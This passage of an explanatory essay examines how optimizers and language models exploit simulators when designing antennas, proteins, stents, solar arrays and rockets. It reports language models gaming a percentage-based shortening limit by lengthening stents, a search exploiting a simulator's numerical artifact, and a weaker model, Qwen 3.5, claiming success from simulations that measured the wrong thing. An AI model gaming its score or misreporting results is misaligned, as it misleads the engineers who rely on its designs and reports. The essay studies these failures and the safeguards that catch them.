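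All three reported designs worked, but three is a small sample. Even if only 37% of such designs worked, all three would still work about 5% of the time. Engineers also measured NASA's antenna before it flew, so NASA wasn't relying on simulation alone.

Even when the equations are known, a simulation can be wrong if the program solves them inaccurately. The equations for stress in a solid are well established, but the checkerboards still appeared because the program solved them badly for that pattern. The antenna benefited from both a good theory and shapes that the program could compute accurately.

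### Proteins that a predictor liked too much

Protein designers have tested far more designs than antenna engineers have, because a laboratory can make dozens of proteins at once. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines the shape it folds into. Designers usually check their designs with a program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 rather than a physics simulator. AlphaFold2 learned to predict shapes from the sequences and structures of known proteins, and it gives each prediction a confidence score.

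In *Hallucinating Symmetric Protein Assemblies*, Wicky and colleagues (2022) started from random sequences, changed a few amino acids at a time, and kept the changes that made AlphaFold2 more confident that several copies of the protein would fold and fit together in a symmetric ring or cluster. The search produced many new shapes in which AlphaFold2 had high confidence. But when bacteria made these proteins in the laboratory, most were useless because they clumped together instead of staying dissolved.

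The designers fixed the problem by keeping the shapes that the search had found and using a separate model, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them. *Robust Deep Learning–Based Protein Sequence Design Using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022) describes this model, which does the reverse of AlphaFold2 by taking a shape and proposing a sequence likely to fold into it. Of 96 redesigned proteins, roughly three quarters were soluble and about half had the intended form. Crystal structures of seven of Wicky's assemblies closely matched the computer models.

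This is unusually close to a controlled experiment on where an exploit lies. The shapes were mostly sound, since new sequences could fold into them. The fault was in the original sequences, which the search had repeatedly adjusted to score well on one predictor. ProteinMPNN's sequences were not adjusted in this way, and they tended to be more like those of real proteins. But ProteinMPNN was trained on much the same collection of known structures as AlphaFold2, so redesigning the sequences with it could leave in place an error that comes from gaps in that collection.

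Designers of *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a virus or a receptor, have made similar progress. They used to rely on Rosetta, a program that scores designs largely by physical energy, and had to test thousands of designs to find a few that worked. *Improving de novo Protein Binder Design with Deep Learning* (Bennett et al., 2023) found that checking Rosetta's designs with a learned predictor raised the success rate nearly tenfold. The predictor was not used in the search, and it scored the designs on a different basis.

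*One-Shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) shows that people can now run a strong search safely. BindCraft follows the derivatives of AlphaFold2's score, which gives it far more information about the checker than random mutation would. It then uses a version of ProteinMPNN to rewrite the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, and checks the result with another version of AlphaFold2 and with Rosetta. Between 10% and 100% of the tested designs bound, depending on the target.

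An average success rate doesn't show whether failures cluster. Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one binder for half of the targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce at least one binder for about 97% of targets. So either some targets are much harder than others or designs for the same target tend to fail together, and probably both. A team that builds five of its AI's bracket designs for the same load should therefore expect less protection than five independent tests would give.

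### How the domains compare

The earlier theory suggests that success in simulation should transfer better to reality when the equations are known, when the designs stay within the range where someone has checked the simulator, and when a second model screens them. The cases only partly support this. Some success rates are based on many designs and others on repeated trials of one design, so they can't be ranked.

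| Case | Checker used in the search | What people counted | How many worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobi and colleagues, measured noise | Simulator fitted to the robot | 10 controllers | All matched at 6 out of 10 or better |
| *RoboBuilder*, first simulator | Physics with published part data | 15 robots | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Physics, actions limited by real data | Trials on eight tasks | 89.9% |
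| ST5 antennas | Electromagnetic equations | 3 designs | All |
| Wicky's first proteins | Learned predictor | Soluble proteins | A minority |
| The same kind of proteins, rewritten | Second learned model | 96 proteins | About three quarters soluble |
| BindCraft | Learned predictor, then other models | Binders for each target | 10% to 100% |

Known equations alone are a poor guide to whether a simulated design will work when built. People have understood the mechanics of wheels and pins for centuries, but all fifteen of the first *RoboBuilder* robots failed because the simulator had the wrong values for tyre grip and the strength of a pin. Protein predictors don't solve physical equations, yet designs made with them now often work. Success seems to depend more on how many uncertain quantities affect the result and whether anyone has measured them.

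There is better evidence for staying close to cases where the simulator has been checked. Doing so helped the robot hand, and the wall-sliding agents are an example of what can happen otherwise. The protein repair also fits, since it replaced strange sequences with more natural ones, but it introduced a second model at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped. Bennett's tenfold gain is clearer evidence that adding a second model helps, because the designs stayed the same and only the filter changed.

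The bracket is like the antenna in that its elastic stress can be calculated from well-tested equations and a few properties of the alloy, so a careful calculation should transfer fairly well. Its bolted joints, its fatigue life and any thin walls that might buckle are more like the robots' tyres and pins, so an engineer should physically test these first.

These success rates are probably too optimistic, because teams publish designs that worked. Suppose that 70% of designs of some kind work and that ten teams each build three. About a third of the teams will see all three succeed, and if only those teams write papers, the published success rate will be 100%. Protein designers are less prone to this bias because they usually report how many designs they tested, but they still choose which targets to write about.

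The optimizers were also much weaker than the designers that people worry about. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning have no information about what a simulator leaves out. Even BindCraft, which uses the derivatives of the score, has no information about which of AlphaFold2's predictions are wrong. *RoboBuilder*'s language-model agents are the closest to a knowledgeable designer, but their engineering knowledge wasn't enough to identify the simulator's error about the pins, and they had no other way to discover it until someone built the robots.

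## A 2026 stent designed by a language model through simulation

In November 2026, Starostina and colleagues reported a more direct study of a knowledgeable designer, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned a stent using a professional stress-analysis program. Nobody built the designs, but the team checked one in a second, fuller simulation.

### The task and the score

A stent is a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. This one starts as a magnesium tube 16 millimeters across, which a laser cuts into five rings of zigzag struts. A crimping tool squeezes it to about 10 millimeters, and a balloon then expands it to about 23. The metal strains most at the 60 *crowns*, the bends of the zigzag. Magnesium alloys tolerate less strain than the metals in permanent stents, so whether the stent gets damaged depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

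Simulating the full process took 17 hours for the original design, so GPT-6 Astra used a reduced simulation that takes about two hours. The reduced version skips the crimping and expands the stent directly from the size at which it was cut. Each design's score is the 90th percentile of the permanent strains in its 60 crowns, and lower is better. A new design also had to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more as it expanded, and use no more metal.

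The model wrote short files that could set about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model, from the width of the struts to small bumps on the edge of a single crown. Scripts then built, meshed and simulated each design and returned the strains throughout the part, so the model never operated the stress program directly. It was limited to 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

GPT-6 Astra lowered the score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for about $19 in model fees. Three quarters of the gain came from its first three designs. The best design has longer legs and thicker crown tips, which spread the bending over more metal. An engineer can follow that explanation, unlike the one for the bracket.

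Some of a winning score may be luck, because each design gets a new mesh and the mesh alone changes the score slightly. To measure this, the team rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimeter thinner. All four scored worse, by up to 0.0031, as the optimizer's curse predicts for designs chosen for their good scores. The best design scored only 0.0003 worse, so luck with the mesh explains almost none of its gain. But a rebuild can't reveal an error that every mesh shares.

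### The check in a fuller simulation

The fuller simulation follows the stent through crimping and expansion and models damage as the growth of tiny pores in the metal. The team never showed it to GPT-6 Astra. They used it to check an earlier design from the pilot sessions, which had scored 25% better than the original, but not the final design with the 32% gain.

| Result in the fuller simulation | Original | GPT-6 Astra's earlier design |
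|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strains | | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown | | 24% lower |
| Porosity at the worst spot | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Diameter at which pores there start to merge | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Share of metal past that damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Force needed for crimping | | About 16% higher |

The worst damage fell by 63%, but more of the metal passed the damage threshold. This is consistent with the score, which rewarded lower strain in the worst crowns but didn't measure how much metal was strained. In the fuller simulation, facing crown tips also touched at full crimp. The reduced simulation had no crimping step, so neither this problem nor the extra force could affect the score.

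The fuller simulation adds crimping and damage and uses a different alloy, so its 14% and the reduced simulation's 25% don't measure the same thing. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploiting the reduced simulation.

By a rough calculation, crimping could account for most of the drop without any simulator exploit. In the reduced simulation, the stent's diameter grows by 7 millimeters, from 16 to 23. In the fuller one, it shrinks by 6 and then grows by 13, a total change of 19 millimeters, of which 12 have no counterpart in the reduced simulation. After crimping alone, the new design was about 12% less strained than the original. If strain builds up in proportion to the change in diameter, and the design keeps this 12% advantage for the extra 12 millimeters and its 25% advantage for the other 7, its overall advantage would be about 17%, although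 real strain doesn't add up this simply.

A cleaner test would run both designs through the expansion alone in each simulation, with the same alloy throughout. Testing ten designs would also show whether those that score best in the reduced simulation still score best in the fuller one.

### With and without the physics

Sceptics expect an optimizer that understands its task to avoid the mistakes of a naive one, and the pilot sessions provide a little evidence for this. Given the original design's results and a description of the stent in a single call, GPT-6 Astra proposed uniform struts without the narrowed crown tips, which lowered the score by 7.5%. Starostina and colleagues then sent the same numbers without the physics, using names such as "p1" for the dimensions and "fixed points" for the supports. This time the model moved a link away from a crown near one of the supports.

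The supports are three points that keep the simulated stent from sliding or turning. They put false loads on the six crowns next to them, so the language model had changed the design to avoid an artifact of the simulation. The change didn't improve the score, and it made the stent shorten 66% more.

This was only one call, and two of the three answers from calls that described the stent also made it longer. A longer stent shortens less as a percentage of its length, but this is no real improvement. Understanding the physics may have kept the model away from the supports, but it didn't stop the model from using this loophole in the specification.

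The model also accepted false results when the team replayed part of the final run and swapped the strain results among crowns of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra then made 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. Fourteen were among the five worst crowns in the false results, and only one was among the five worst in the correct results. When the model was given the correct results, 12 of 18 were among the correct five. The test was meant to show that the model uses its simulation results, and it did, but it also suggests that a plausible simulator error could mislead the model. An engineer might have missed the swap too, since the crowns were so similar.

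The model's final report is more encouraging. According to the report, shifts in the support points changed which crowns were most strained. It recommends a finer mesh and tests with different supports. It also includes the kind of warning the bracket team would want, that the results don't validate the stent against fracture or fatigue, or for clinical use.

### A conventional optimizer on the same stent

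The team also ran Tosca, a commercial program that improves a shape by moving the surface nodes of its mesh, on the original stent for 15 simulations. Tosca was set to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. The stent's score had improved by 10% by the third simulation and did not improve further. That peak stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in small patches near the links and supports. The set-up kept those patches fixed and excluded them from the stress target.

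The material data made this harder to detect. They ended at a strain of 0.177, and the program held the stress constant at 247.5 megapascals beyond that point. The most strained element reached 0.47, so its calculated stress was the same as it would have been at 0.2. Leaving out the patches was a fault in the objective, whereas the constant stress was a simulator error.

This doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra did better because it understood the physics, because it also had the actual score, all the limits and the strain everywhere, while Tosca had only its target and the metal volume. Starostina and colleagues add that an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings. Tosca improved the score by another 14% and didn't drift when it started from the design GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call.

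A smaller test comes close to the missing experiment proposed earlier, with a coarse simulation as the proxy and a finer one as the true measure. Tosca and four language models reshaped a hole in a flat plate to reduce the peak stress at its edge. They used a coarse mesh with 16 elements along a quarter of the hole's edge, and the team then recalculated the stress with 96 elements along the same length.

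| Hole | How far the coarse mesh understated the peak stress |
|---|---|
| Original circle | About 5% |
| Language models' designs | 4% to 10% |
| Tosca's best design | 13% |

The figure for the circle follows from the stresses the team reports on the two meshes. The coarse mesh underestimated the stress even before anyone optimized the hole. Tosca more than doubled this error by making a sharp step in the edge that 16 elements couldn't resolve. The language models increased it less, or not at all.

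Their knowledge may not be the reason. The design files allowed them only smooth bumps, and they knew that the result would be judged on a finer mesh. One run explicitly corrected for it. Seven of their ten runs beat Tosca on the finer mesh.

### Simulations that measured the wrong thing

People wrote the stent's simulation set-up. In separate sessions, six language models had to write their own set-ups for a simpler task, shaping a bar to strain as little as possible when pulled. The best answer was already known to be a uniform bar. Five of the models produced a correct set-up in 10 of 11 sessions.

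The weakest, Qwen 3.5, managed it in only one of nine. In three others, it reported success based on a simulation that ran but measured something else. One simulation used an elastic material instead of a material that deforms permanently, another had no pulling force, and the third recorded no strain. The stronger models avoided these mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that simulation checks simply get less reliable as models improve.

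In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents simulate more than 400 configurations of a drone wing. None failed in meshing or solving, and the paper presents this "100% success rate" as evidence that the system is trustworthy. That rate shows that the software ran reliably, but a set-up like Qwen's, with no pulling force, could also run without errors.

### The rules that closed loopholes

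Starostina and colleagues set four rules to close loopholes that could decide a comparison:

- They fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first call to the model.
- A design that failed to build, mesh or solve used up a simulation and could never count as valid.
- Every limit was an absolute value, so a design couldn't meet it by changing a denominator, as the longer stents would have done.
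- Two designs counted as different only if their scores differed by more than rebuilding could explain.

Other choices helped too. Scripts built and meshed every design from scratch, so distortions couldn't accumulate in one mesh. Each design had to be a single solid with no crown narrower than 0.57 millimeters. Scoring by the 90th percentile also reduced the reward for avoiding the supports. When the team moved the supports on the original stent to another ring, the highest crown strain fell by 10%, but the score fell by only 1.4%.

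The team didn't run GPT-6 Astra without these rules, so it's unknown how much the rules contributed to the good result. The absolute limit on shortening was unnecessary for the final design, which shortens by 3.1% of its length, compared with 3.4% for the original. But the limit may have kept the search from wasting simulations on longer stents.

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) started with fewer safeguards. Their language model wrote programs that generated arrangements of solar panels, and an optics simulator calculated how much energy each arrangement would collect in a day. The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of the panels floated in the air. The team then added a check that every panel was connected to the ground.

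The next search produced tiny slivers and stacked panels with gaps of less than a millimeter. The simulator did not treat panels this close together as solid, so light passed through them and several panels could collect the same light. The floating panels came from a missing constraint, but the slivers and stacks exploited a numerical artifact in the simulator. After further patches, the best design beat an earlier human design with the same panel area by only 2.9%.

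The stent rules would have excluded both floating parts and slivers. This suggests the rules mattered, but the solar search also tried about 200 designs per run, while GPT-6 Astra tried 14.

The solar case also shows that a score can't be trusted just because a physics program computed it. *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of tasks in which language models design neutron instruments, says its reward "cannot hallucinate, because it is a ray trace", but Brenner's simulator also traced rays. A conservation law gives *NeutronGym* better protection by limiting the beam's intensity, much as the aircraft's kinetic energy limited what Feldt's brakes could achieve.

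Other teams keep the rules or the scoring out of the designer's control. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) uses scripts to block invalid energy systems before they reach the simulator. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), a supervising agent recomputes the performance of analog circuits from the raw simulated signals instead of relying on the design agent's numbers. These checks can catch rule-breaking or false reports, but they don't correct a simulator that models the physics wrongly.

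### How far the stent result extends

The stent result comes from one part, one frontier model and two runs, the first of which helped the team develop the method. The starting point was an openly published research design rather than a current commercial stent, and its narrow crown tips left plenty of room for real improvement. By the relative-ease argument, exploits should be rare on such a task. The result is therefore weak evidence about parts that are already close to their physical limits. With only 14 designs, the model also had few chances to encounter a rare simulator error.

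### Designs that people built

Few designs by language models have been physically tested. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) has agents design mechanisms from 46 families and judges them by how they work in simulation, but it illustrates its method with only one printed prototype.

In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) flew four 3D-printed rockets that they had designed with a language-model system. All four flew stably. The two with altimeters reached 276 and 479 meters, 19% and 16% below the predictions of the flight simulator OpenRocket. Only two rockets were fit to fly again after recovery. A third broke apart when its parachute charge fired about four seconds late, and the fourth failed to separate and hit the ground at high speed.

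These shortfalls are a reality gap, but simulator exploits probably didn't cause them. The system was designing for stable flight rather than maximum altitude, so a design gained little from having its altitude overestimated. Pak and colleagues attribute the late charge to how precisely they had adjusted its delay. They also did much of the detailed work themselves, and the most successful rocket had the most human involvement.

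The altitudes also show why agreement between simulators can mislead. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler flight program that agrees with stored OpenRocket results to within 4%. If it agreed that closely on the two rockets with altimeters, both programs would have predicted altitudes well above those measured. Chandrasekhar and colleagues therefore treat agreement between tools that share assumptions as a sign of consistency, not as physical validation.

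Simulation matches hardware most closely for software. In *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote twelve signal-processing routines for a radio chip and ran them on the real chip only at the end. The hardware test found no difference from the simulation for any of them. A digital chip follows instructions that its makers specified, so a simulator can reproduce its behavior exactly. No stress simulation can match a magnesium stent or a metal bracket that closely, because the material's properties have to be measured and vary from piece to piece.
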